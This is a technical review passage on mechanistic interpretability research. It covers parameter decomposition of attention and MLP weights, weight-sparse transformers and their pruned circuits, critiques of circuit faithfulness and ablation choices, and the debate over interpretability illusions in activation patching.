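The query and key matrices of an attention layer contain all of its heads side by side. A subcomponent therefore reads one direction of the stream for every head, and its write direction has a separate slice for each. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the score of head $h$ becomes a sum over pairs of a query part $c$ and a key part $c'$:

$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (x_i \cdot v_c)\,\big(u^h_c \cdot R_\tau\, u^h_{c'}\big)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

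$R_\tau$ is the rotation that encodes the distance $\tau$ between the two positions. Suppose the query part is 2 and the key part is 3. If the middle factor in one head is 0.8 for the previous token and 0.1 for a token ten places back, the pair adds 4.8 to the previous token's score and 0.6 to the more distant token's score. If the middle factor in another head is 0.3 for the previous token, the same pair would add 1.8 to that token's score.

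*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies this to layer 1 (the second layer), which has 15 living query parts and 48 living key parts. One head in this layer is an ordinary previous-token head, which puts about 60% of its attention on the token before. Several others also attend heavily to recent tokens.

One query part and one key part produce much of this attention in all of these heads. The query part is needed on 96.7% of tokens and the key part on 99.8%, and they interact most strongly when tokens are close together. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query part had no visible effect on average attention to recent tokens. The removal experiment is much better evidence that a computation is spread across heads than the fact that VPD's attention parts tend to have nonzero weights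 in every head.

The heads seem to use this shared attention to move different information. They mostly read from different directions of the stream, overlapping about as much as random matrices would, or less, though the measured differences from chance were small. If they do move different information, six heads together could carry more about the previous token than one head can.

The same query part also pairs with a key part for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, which draws attention to those tokens at a range that varies by head. A head-by-head description of layer 1 would list several previous-token heads and several punctuation heads, while a description by parts has just two behaviours that share a query part.

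### An "it is" detector

Another query part in layer 1 responds to linking verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems". It responds strongly to the verb in both "he was" and "it was", but its causal importance is usually high only when a word like "it" or "there" comes before the verb.

The query part interacts strongly with two key parts, one that responds to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Neither key part is active after "he", so the query part has nothing to match and removing it changes little. After "it", the query and key readings multiply, and one head (with some help from a second) attends from the verb back to "it". This information helps the model because "it is" and "there is" tend to continue differently from "he is".

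The detector can mistakenly make a verb late in a passage attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, because the match depends on the two words and only weakly on how far apart they are. Unlike the previous-token finding, the evidence for this one comes from the weights and example texts, not from an experiment that removes the pair.

### From "princess" to "her"

To follow a prediction through all four layers, the researchers drew attribution graphs with subcomponents as the nodes. The strength of an edge is

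$$\text{source activation} \times \text{source importance} \times \text{gradient of the target}$$

with the gradient blocked at all other parts, so that only the direct effect counts. They then learned new importances for one prediction, keeping only the parts that it needs.

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The graph for this prediction has 150 parts. Its two strongest routes are fairly easy to follow:

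1. At "princess", parts of the first MLP layer respond to words associated with women. Attention in the last layer carries this to "lost", using query and key parts that are active almost everywhere, and an output part raises "her". Removing that output part from the full model changes its top prediction to "his".
2. At "lost", parts of the first and third MLP layers respond to the verb and raise the probability of a pronoun.

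A similar graph for "The prince lost" shares 95 of these parts but lacks the ones that carry femaleness. The parts on its corresponding route are active in both male and female contexts, but more often in male ones. This suggests that "his" is the default unless the text contradicts it.

The researchers also pruned the princess graph without the adversary, keeping just enough parts to predict "her" with everything else switched off. Six parts were enough, and they gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the original model's. But the probability fell below 0.0005 when an optimiser could switch the other parts back on in whatever combination did the most harm. With the 150-part graph, the same test lowered it only to 0.443.

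The six parts are enough to produce the answer, but they don't explain what stops the model from giving other answers. The researchers think many circuits in earlier work have the same fault, because the methods that found them removed everything outside the circuit in one fixed way. How serious this fault is depends partly on how robust a circuit should be, which they leave open. The larger graph is also an incomplete explanation, because they traced only two routes through it and did not try to interpret the rest.

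### A hand edit

If a part reads one thing and writes another, someone should be able to change what it writes. The researchers found six parts in the third MLP layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. They took one of them and replaced its write direction $u$ so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", as in the surprised face ":o":

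$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \Big(u + \alpha\,\frac{w_o}{\lVert w_o \rVert}\Big)\,v^{\top}$$

Here $w_o$ is the direction that raises the logit of "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The minus sign is needed because this part's reading $v \cdot x$ is negative on emoticons. With a reading of −2 and $\alpha = 3$, the edited part adds 6 units of the "o" direction.

ROME also changes a matrix by a rank-one term, but it calculates the key from prompts about a chosen subject. Here the read direction came from the decomposition, and the edit itself required no training. The edit made "o" much more likely after the start of an emoticon, with some side effects on other text.

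The researchers compared the edit with LoRA, a conventional training method that trains a small low-rank addition to a matrix. At the same level of success, LoRA trained on 947 examples caused fewer side effects than the edit, both near the emoticons and across the whole dataset. LoRA trained on only 10 examples caused fewer side effects near the emoticons but more across the dataset. The researchers say they chose emoticons because the model had parts dedicated to them. A behaviour spread over hundreds of parts would be much harder to edit this way.

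### Larger models

VPD has fully decomposed only small models. Two methods from later in 2026 approach trained weights differently. In August, Yan and colleagues proposed sparse weight decomposition, which looks for sparse representations of the weights from which researchers can extract circuits. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) consider that method's results hard to interpret. They published their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), in September.

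ASPD ties every part of a matrix to one feature of the residual stream. An encoder like that of a sparse autoencoder finds the active features, and feature $c$ switches on part $c$:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c, \qquad g_c = 1 \text{ if feature } c \text{ is active, otherwise } 0$$

ASPD trains the active features to reconstruct the stream and the active parts to reconstruct the matrix's own output $Wx$, so its error signal is computed directly at the matrix. VPD must evaluate each part by its effect on the final prediction, which may be dozens of layers away in a large model.

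Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models. In the largest, Qwen-3-8B, they chose the attention output matrix of layer 17. On an MLP matrix of Gemma 2 2B, a judge model identified the example that did not belong 62% of the time for ASPD and 20% of the time for VPD, where 20% is the rate expected from guessing. VPD's parts also tended to be active on the same tokens as each other, with an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD. Adding the local error signal to VPD improved its results, but ASPD still performed better.

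This is a poor result for VPD in a larger model, though it comes from a competing method's developers, and VPD needs careful tuning for each new model. On the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 small, ASPD also recovered parts for spotting the duplicate name, induction and S-inhibition, without using labels from the known circuit. To connect parts in different layers, Cao and colleagues multiplied two quantities: how strongly the earlier part writes when the later part is active, and how well the earlier part's write direction matches the later part's read direction.

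ASPD loses some of the advantages of parameter decomposition. Its training doesn't require the parts to add up to the original matrix, and Cao and colleagues left out VPD's random and adversarial removals because they had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. The parts therefore only have to reproduce the matrix's output when the encoder switches on the right ones. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their formula, so ASPD, like a transcoder, may reach the right output by different steps than the original model.

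## Training models with few connections

Every method described so far is a way to interpret a model that has already been trained. Researchers can also train a model differently so that it is easier to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes an early attempt in which researchers changed the activation function in MLP layers. This made the neurons easier to interpret, but some of the superposition seems to have moved elsewhere through the normalisation step. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues made a more drastic change at OpenAI by training transformers in which almost every weight is zero.

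### Keeping only the largest weights

The researchers trained small GPT-2-style transformers, most with eight layers, on Python code generated by larger models. After each training step, they set all entries of every weight matrix to zero except those largest in absolute value. For example, if a matrix has the entries 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −1.2 and only two can be nonzero, they keep 0.9 and −1.2. The optimiser still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a weight can become nonzero again if a later step makes it large enough.

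Training starts with a dense model and gradually lowers the share of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Gao and colleagues also added a dense table of token pairs that feeds directly into the logits, so that the model doesn't use its few nonzero weights to learn which tokens often follow each other.

A neuron with only a few connections can't read a concept that is spread over hundreds of dimensions of the residual stream. This pushes the model to represent each concept in a few places, which is roughly the opposite of superposition.

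With so few nonzero weights, it is practical to describe circuits in the finest possible detail. A node is one neuron, one dimension of a head's queries, keys or values, or one dimension of the stream that a layer reads or writes. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one dimension and writes one dimension makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

### Pruning to the smallest circuit

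Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some Python code. One asks whether a variable should be followed by `.add` or `+=`, which depends on whether an earlier line made it a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still does well, by learning an on-off switch for every node and minimising

$$\text{task loss} + c \times (\text{number of nodes left on})$$

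A node that is off stays at its average value over the training text (mean ablation). The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

The circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Part of this gap probably comes from measuring size by counting edges, because nearly every weight in a dense model is nonzero, so nearly all the nodes that could be connected are. Regardless of this comparison, the sparse circuits are small enough for someone to read in full. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the model does need them.

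### Closing a quotation mark

In the simplest task the model has to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps:

1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP layer respond. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, a head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. Its query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and brings back the sign that tells the two kinds apart.

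Suppose, with invented numbers, that the opening quotation mark gets an attention score of 6 and four other tokens get 0. The mark then receives 99% of the attention. If it is a double mark, with a value of +1, the head writes +0.99. Output weights of +2 for the double closing mark and −2 for the single one then put the double mark ahead by 3.96 logits, which gives it a probability of 98% if these are the only candidates. If the opening mark is single, its value is −1 and the single closing mark leads by the same amount.

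This explains both where the head attends and what it writes, down to individual weights. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect its four main components to the rest of the model. Some nodes keep the same meaning on all of the training text, but others don't.

### Counting brackets by averaging

In a second task, the model must choose whether to close a list with `]` or, if the list is nested inside another, with `]]`. To do this, it needs some measure of the current nesting depth.

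1. The embedding of an opening bracket sets off a "bracket detector" in the values of a head in layer 2.
2. That head's queries are close to zero and its keys are constant, so it attends equally to every token. Its output is therefore the average of the detector over the text so far, which the model uses as its measure of depth.
3. A head in layer 4 uses the depth as its query. It has an attention sink (here a learned constant in the softmax, not a token), which takes nearly all of the attention unless the depth is high enough. Only then does the head write a signal for `]]`.

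The average is a poor substitute for a count, because it also depends on the length of the text. In the following invented example, the second head gives every token a score of 60 times the average, and the sink has a score of 11:

| Text | Tokens | Open brackets | Average | Attention not on the sink | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 6% | `]` |
| Nested list | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 96% | `]]` |
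| Long nested list | 20 | 2 | 0.1 | 12% | `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 96% | `]]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues tried both kinds of trick on the full model. A comment with unmatched brackets made it close a flat list as if it were nested, and very long nested lists made it output `]`. The second failure also occurred in the pruned circuit and in dense models of similar ability. This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because the researchers used the circuit to predict a mistake that nobody had been looking for. The failure in dense models suggests that they also estimate depth using something like an average, though a different mechanism could fail on long lists too.

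The published circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it is simplified. Gao and colleagues removed a head in layer 3 that does nearly the same job as the one in layer 2, and scaled up the remaining signal to compensate. The attention dimensions and neurons they left out have 1,217 edges to the rest of the model.

Gao and colleagues interpreted one more circuit, which tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the position of its value, and a later head uses the name to find that position and copies the value back. The later head relies on the first much as an induction head relies on a previous-token head. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day to interpret, and Gao and colleagues chose them because they looked simple. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

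### Bridges to dense models

A readable model of Python brackets has limited use if the models people care about work differently. Gao and colleagues therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their residual streams before every attention and MLP layer. In each bridge, an encoder converts the dense model's activations into sparse ones, and a decoder converts them back.

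Besides the usual loss on text, training penalises errors in the translation. It also penalises hybrid runs, which start in one model and cross a bridge into the other, when their predictions differ from the dense model's. Two models with $L$ layers can be mixed in $2^L$ ways, so training covers only the runs that cross once.

A change to one node of the sparse model then has a counterpart in the dense one:

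$$\Delta_{\text{dense}} = s\,(a' - a)\,g$$

where $a$ is the node's actual activation, $a'$ is its activation on a contrasting prompt, $g$ is the direction the bridge assigns to the node, and $s$ sets the strength from 0 to 1. In a four-layer dense model, changing the "kind of quotation mark" node from double to single made a single closing mark much more likely. A node for lines that should end in a colon, such as `while True`, had a weaker effect in the same direction.

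These two cases show that single nodes of a sparse model can correspond to usable directions in a dense one. They don't establish that the dense model has the same circuit, since a direction can be effective even if the dense model computes or reads it differently.

### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Some of this is waste that better training could remove, such as neurons that never become active. The rest is harder to avoid, because graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and the nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered. On Nvidia's H100, the units built for blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

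With the number of nonzero weights held fixed, wider models predicted code better and had smaller circuits. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones. They suggest building sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3 to learn which circuits are common, or bridging a large model only on a narrow set of inputs, such as those where it might deceive someone.

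### Circuits that are readable but wrong

In February 2026, Drori replicated the main result on models trained on short stories in simple English, but argued that the pruned circuits can misrepresent the model. The tasks were to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, to choose "him" or "her" in a sentence with two people, and to end a sentence with a period or a question mark. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on the first two tasks, but the difference was less consistent on the third. The circuits also looked interpretable, but four tests cast doubt on them.

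The first used a nonsense task in which the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got this right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real pronoun task. The model had presumably never learned such a rule, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that serve other purposes.

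The second compared attention patterns. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit used the same head but none of its queries or keys, so the head attended equally to everything. The circuit still worked because the only values left in it respond to names. Someone reading this circuit would conclude that the head finds names by their values, although the full model finds them with attention.

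Drori next compared how individual nodes behaved before and after pruning. One node was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

The last test shows that a pruned circuit can be a poor basis for predicting how the full model behaves on other kinds of sentences. In the sentences used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so choosing the pronoun that matches the first person gives the same answer as choosing the one that doesn't match the second. Drori pruned the same model 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits almost never gave the right answer when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right answer an average probability of 81% in these cases,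 so it can't have been relying on the rule that those circuits follow.

Normalisation causes part of the trouble. Pruning shrinks the final stream vector, and the normalisation step scales it back up, so a few nodes can have a much larger effect than they do in the full model. Holding the scale at its original value led to larger circuits. These circuits generalised better in one model but worse in another, so normalisation is not the whole explanation.

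Gao and colleagues had already conceded part of this, writing that their circuits fail stricter tests of faithfulness, in which a supposedly irrelevant node may take any value it has on real text and not just its average. But they thought mean ablation was unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, and the nonsense task is evidence against that. The evidence isn't decisive for their own circuits, because Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of their average, which usually gave smaller circuits. Drori thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have taken about 100 nodes to match a pronoun to a name.

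The critique applies to the pruning, not to sparse training itself. It weakens the figure of 16, which depends entirely on pruning, more than it weakens the account of bracket counting, which made correct predictions about the full model. Researchers could test pruned sparse circuits with the adversarial search that exposed a similar fault in the six-part "princess" graph.

### Explaining one weight at a time

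Another way to avoid the problem is to start from a single weight instead of a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied where in a model's whole training text a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, found the positions where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write 100 short Python rules describing those positions, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`".

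To score a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule holds, and then only where it doesn't. If $\text{CE}_0$ is the normal loss, $\Delta$ is the rise in loss without the weight, and $\text{CE}_f$ and $\text{CE}_{\neg f}$ are the losses in the two partly restored runs, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\neg f} - \text{CE}_0}{\Delta}$$

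and the score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If the rise is only 0.0001 with the weight restored where the rule holds, recovery is 0.9. If it is 0.0008 with the weight restored everywhere else, inverse is 0.2, and the score is 0.8.

A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and holds at no more than half of all positions. The second condition keeps a random rule's score to at most about 0.5, since such a rule scores about as much as the share of positions it covers. The strictest measure, called "robust", requires a reliably high average over ten further samples of text.

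| Model | Same text as the rule | One new sample | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

All figures are shares of sampled nonzero MLP weights. The conference abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reports 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, which matches the column for one new sample. The robust figures are more trustworthy, and the fairest comparison is between the two story models, which differ only in sparsity. The robust share is more than six times as high in the sparse story model as in the dense one, but even in the best model, about 85% of the nonzero weights have no robust explanation.

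Some of those weights may have a role that the rules can't express. One weight in the circuit for quotation marks scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token, and 0.83 when they could refer to tokens up to eight positions back. The choice of language model also shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the four models always ranked in the same order.

Examining single weights can reveal more than examining the neuron they feed. For example, one neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Different weights matter for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. However, a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the model does with it.

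### Attention values between 0 and 1

Sparse weights make the whole model expensive. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, makes a much smaller change, which affects only what a head moves. Each value passes through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$v = \sigma(W_V x)$$

Each entry of $v$ can then act as a detector, near 1 if some property holds at that token and near 0 if it doesn't. Two penalties encourage this during training. One is proportional to $v$ and keeps detectors off by default. The other is proportional to $v(1-v)$, which is largest at ½, so it pushes values away from the middle. Without the sigmoid, the first penalty would achieve nothing, because the model could halve every value and double the output weights. The sigmoid prevents this because the model can make a value small only by switching the detector off.

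A second version builds logic into the head by computing two sets of detectors, $A$ and $B$, and using the products $AB$ ("both") and $A(1-B)$ ("A but not B") as values. With $A = 0.9$ and $B = 0.1$, these are 0.09 and 0.81. This version works better without the first penalty, which tends to switch off both detectors so often that their product is almost never active.

Oskin trained models with 125 million parameters and counted a value as selective if it varied between tokens and was within 0.1 of 0 or 1 more than half the time. In most designs and penalty settings, 44% to 62% of the values were selective, with higher shares in the deeper layers. One selective value responded to words such as "body", "mind" and "idea", and another to words for people. Only about half of the selective values sampled had a clear meaning.

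Most versions scored about as well as an ordinary model on language tests. The clearest loss was in guessing the last word of a passage, where bounding every head with only the first penalty lowered accuracy from 25.4% to 21.4%. With both penalties, accuracy was 23.1%. These results come from one training run per design. An earlier design that forced each head's output to represent vocabulary tokens failed completely, because the heads learned to produce the same output for every input.

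Oskin considers attention patterns already readable and leaves the queries and keys unchanged, so explaining why a head attends where it does still requires a method like QK attribution.

### Making attention sparse after training

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start from an existing model and remove most of the connections between tokens. They add a gate to each one, which is open with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$ and otherwise blocks the connection completely. A score of −4, for example, leaves the gate open 1.8% of the time. Further training then solves

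$$\min \sum_{i,j} \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau$$

where the sum also runs over all heads and layers, and $\tau$ is close to the original model's loss. The pressure to close gates rises while the loss is below $\tau$ and falls when it is above. Because the gates act after softmax, a head with nothing to do can simply write nothing.

GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. OLMo-7B has 7 billion parameters, far more than any weight-sparse model, and making its attention sparse required only a small low-rank update to its weights.

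Circuits also shrank. Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse version to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right letter when copying a sequence. Across all tasks and both models, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

Sparse connections are especially useful for attribution graphs, where dozens of heads can carry a single edge. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", it took more than forty heads in the original GPT-2 to account for 80% of the link from features for "large" to the answer "small". In the sparse version it took five, all of which read from "large" and wrote at the last position. Finding the heads that carry a graph's edges took minutes in the sparse version instead of hours.

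But further training changes the model, so these circuits describe the sparse version. The original GPT-2 may copy letters in a more roundabout way, even though its loss is nearly the same. Draye and colleagues also found their circuits by keeping the highest-ranked parts and freezing the rest, choosing for each model whichever way of freezing gave the smallest circuit. Some of Drori's doubts about pruning therefore apply to these circuits too.

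## Checking whether an explanation is true to the model

Drori's nonsense task showed that pruning can produce a tidy circuit for a rule the model had presumably never learned, so a circuit that gives the right answers may still describe the model wrongly. To catch a wrong explanation, researchers need to use it to predict what will happen when they change something inside the model, and the prediction must be able to fail.

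### Four criteria for a circuit

The two basic predictions are about keeping a circuit and removing it. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, write them as a pair of interventions. If $S$ is the circuit, $z_i$ is the activation of part $i$ and $\mu_i$ is the average of that activation over reference texts, then

$$z_i^{\text{keep}} = \begin{cases} z_i & i \in S \\ \mu_i & i \notin S \end{cases} \qquad\qquad z_i^{\text{remove}} = \begin{cases} \mu_i & i \in S \\ z_i & i \notin S \end{cases}$$

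A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives when everything else in the model is removed. It is necessary if removing the circuit alone makes the behaviour disappear.

A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the behaviour. One test is to remove the same parts from the circuit and the full model and compare the effects, as Wang and colleagues did with the GPT-2 circuit that chooses between "Mary" and "John". A circuit is minimal if removing any part lowers its score.

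A circuit can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a model has two paths, A and B, from input to output, and scores 1 if it answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. In one version, either path is enough for the right answer, and in the other, the model needs both.

| Version of the model | Proposed circuit | Score with only the circuit left | Score with only the circuit removed |
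|---|---|---|---|
| Either path is enough | A | 1 | 1 |
| Either path is enough | A and B | 1 | 0 |
| Both paths are needed | A | 0 | 0 |
| Both paths are needed | A and B | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, A is sufficient but not necessary. It is also incomplete, because removing A lowers the circuit's score to 0 but leaves the full model's score at 1. In the third row, A is necessary but not sufficient.

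In the second row, the circuit with both paths is sufficient, necessary and complete, but it fails the simple test of minimality because dropping either path alone changes nothing. A fairer test is to remove B first and then check whether removing A changes the result, which it now does. GPT-2's name movers and their backups are a real example of this redundancy. Kadem and Zheng point out that the usual criteria assume that removing a part has the same effect whatever else is present. When that assumption is false, a part's importance depends on which other parts are present, so no test can measure it as a single value.

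### How the ablation changes the score

All four criteria depend on what "removing" means. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the model (layers, heads, neurons)
- whether to ablate whole parts, the connections between them, or complete paths
- what value to put in (zero, an average, noise, or the value from another prompt)
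- whether to ablate at every token or only at certain ones
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found no two that made the same six choices.

They then retested the Mary-and-John circuit. The published figure, that the circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference, came from mean-ablating heads at chosen token positions. Scores were much higher when they ablated connections instead of heads, and lower when they took replacement values from single prompts instead of an average or ablated at every position. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, which specifies both connections and positions, had a median score well over 100%, so that circuit gave the right name a bigger lead over the wrong one than GPT-2 itself does.

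The percentage of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether the results are averaged across prompts before or after dividing. In an invented example, the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first and then dividing gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher percentages when they divided first.

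Some of this sensitivity is harmless because different ablations test different things. Under zero ablation, a circuit has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation over similar prompts tests only the choice between names. The variation between prompts is more concerning. With one fixed method, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can match the model on average because its errors in opposite directions cancel.

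### Models compiled from programs

Researchers can test explanation methods on a model whose mechanism is already known. The tool Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so that the model runs exactly that program. At each position, one such program outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x".

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues used compiled models to test three automatic methods for finding circuits, and none fully recovered the circuit the researchers took to be correct. Miller and colleagues traced the failure to that reference circuit. In the "x" model, one connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. This connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, because setting it to zero destroys the information, but not under resample ablation, because replacing its value with the one from another input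 changes nothing.

The answer key was based on zero ablation, while the three methods used resample ablation. Miller and colleagues switched the answer key to resample ablation and adapted the two methods that scored whole parts to score connections instead. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly. Even though the compiled program is known exactly, the correct circuit depends on which ablation is used.

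### Patching a direction the model does not use

Heads and layers are often too coarse, since features tend to correspond to directions. Researchers therefore also patch single directions. If $u$ is an activation on the current prompt, $u'$ is the same activation on another prompt, and $v$ is a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

$$u + \big((u' - u)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

which changes only the part of $u$ that lies along $v$. A method called distributed alignment search (DAS) finds $v$ by training. It adjusts $v$ until the patch changes the output in the way that changing some variable should, such as which of two names came first.

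Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can work along a direction that plays no part in the model's normal computation. Their smallest example takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third hidden value carries the input to the output. The first also holds the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

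Suppose a model turns the input 1 into the values (1, 0, 1) and the input 5 into (5, 0, 5), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. We run it on 1 and patch in activations from 5. Patching the third value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, which is correct. Patching along an equal mix of the first and second directions gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. In this second patch, the difference between the inputs comes from the first value, which has no effect on the output, and the patch carries it into the second value, which is always 0 on real inputs. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway.

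MLP layers can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer's output matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the name-position signal in layer 8's MLP neurons and in its residual stream.

| What they patched | Drop in logit difference | Answers that flipped |
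|---|---|---|
| All the MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that the output matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A drop of more than 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. Replacing the entire MLP activation had no useful effect, but replacing one direction within it removed almost half of the model's preference. Most of that effect depended on a component that the output matrix maps to zero.

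The same problem affects fact editing. A patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one change to the weights, so an edit like ROME's could also work by activating a dormant pathway. That would help explain why tracing a fact doesn't predict where editing it will succeed.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They regard a flip rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They also criticise the measure in the middle column, because the logit difference can fall by half while the model behaves just as before, as when a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that circuits usually spread a signal over several parts, so a part that consistently accounts for half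 of the preference matters even if it can't flip the answer alone.

The reply also questions the test that removes the ignored part of a direction. The good direction in the small example is (0, 0, 1), which splits into an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the good direction would fail the test too.

This calculation keeps the remainder at its original length, which is less than 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it would strengthen their case, but if we rescale it to length 1, the patching formula gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5 again. The bad direction also passes the rescaled test, because the output of a single-output network depends on only one direction. So the small example can't show whether the test works. The evidence from GPT-2 is better, especially the contrast between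 patching the whole MLP layer and patching one direction inside it.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger case about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and found the same effect. A direction trained on one pair only has to make the model return one particular answer, and it would probably fail on any other fact. Testing a learned direction on examples outside its training set takes little effort and would catch this problem.

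### Several explanations for one network

A quantity is identifiable if the evidence allows only one value for it. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues asked whether mechanistic interpretability is identifiable. The three-value network is small enough to show why it might not be.

Replace the first two hidden directions with their normalised sum and difference, (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2, and keep the third. The contributions of the three to the output are now

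$$x - x + x$$

One explanation is that the third direction carries the signal and the other two cancel. Another is that the sum direction carries it, while the difference and third directions cancel. Both explanations predict every output exactly, and patching the direction assumed to carry the signal works equally well in both cases. Wu and colleagues consider them two valid descriptions of one computation. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between good and bad directions is artificial in this network. But they argue that in GPT-2 the second kind of explanation would have to combine activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream, which they consider implausible.

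An explanation can therefore pass every test and still be less plausible than another. In other cases, more tests help. For example, sentences with two people of the same gender revealed flaws in many of Drori's pruned circuits.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

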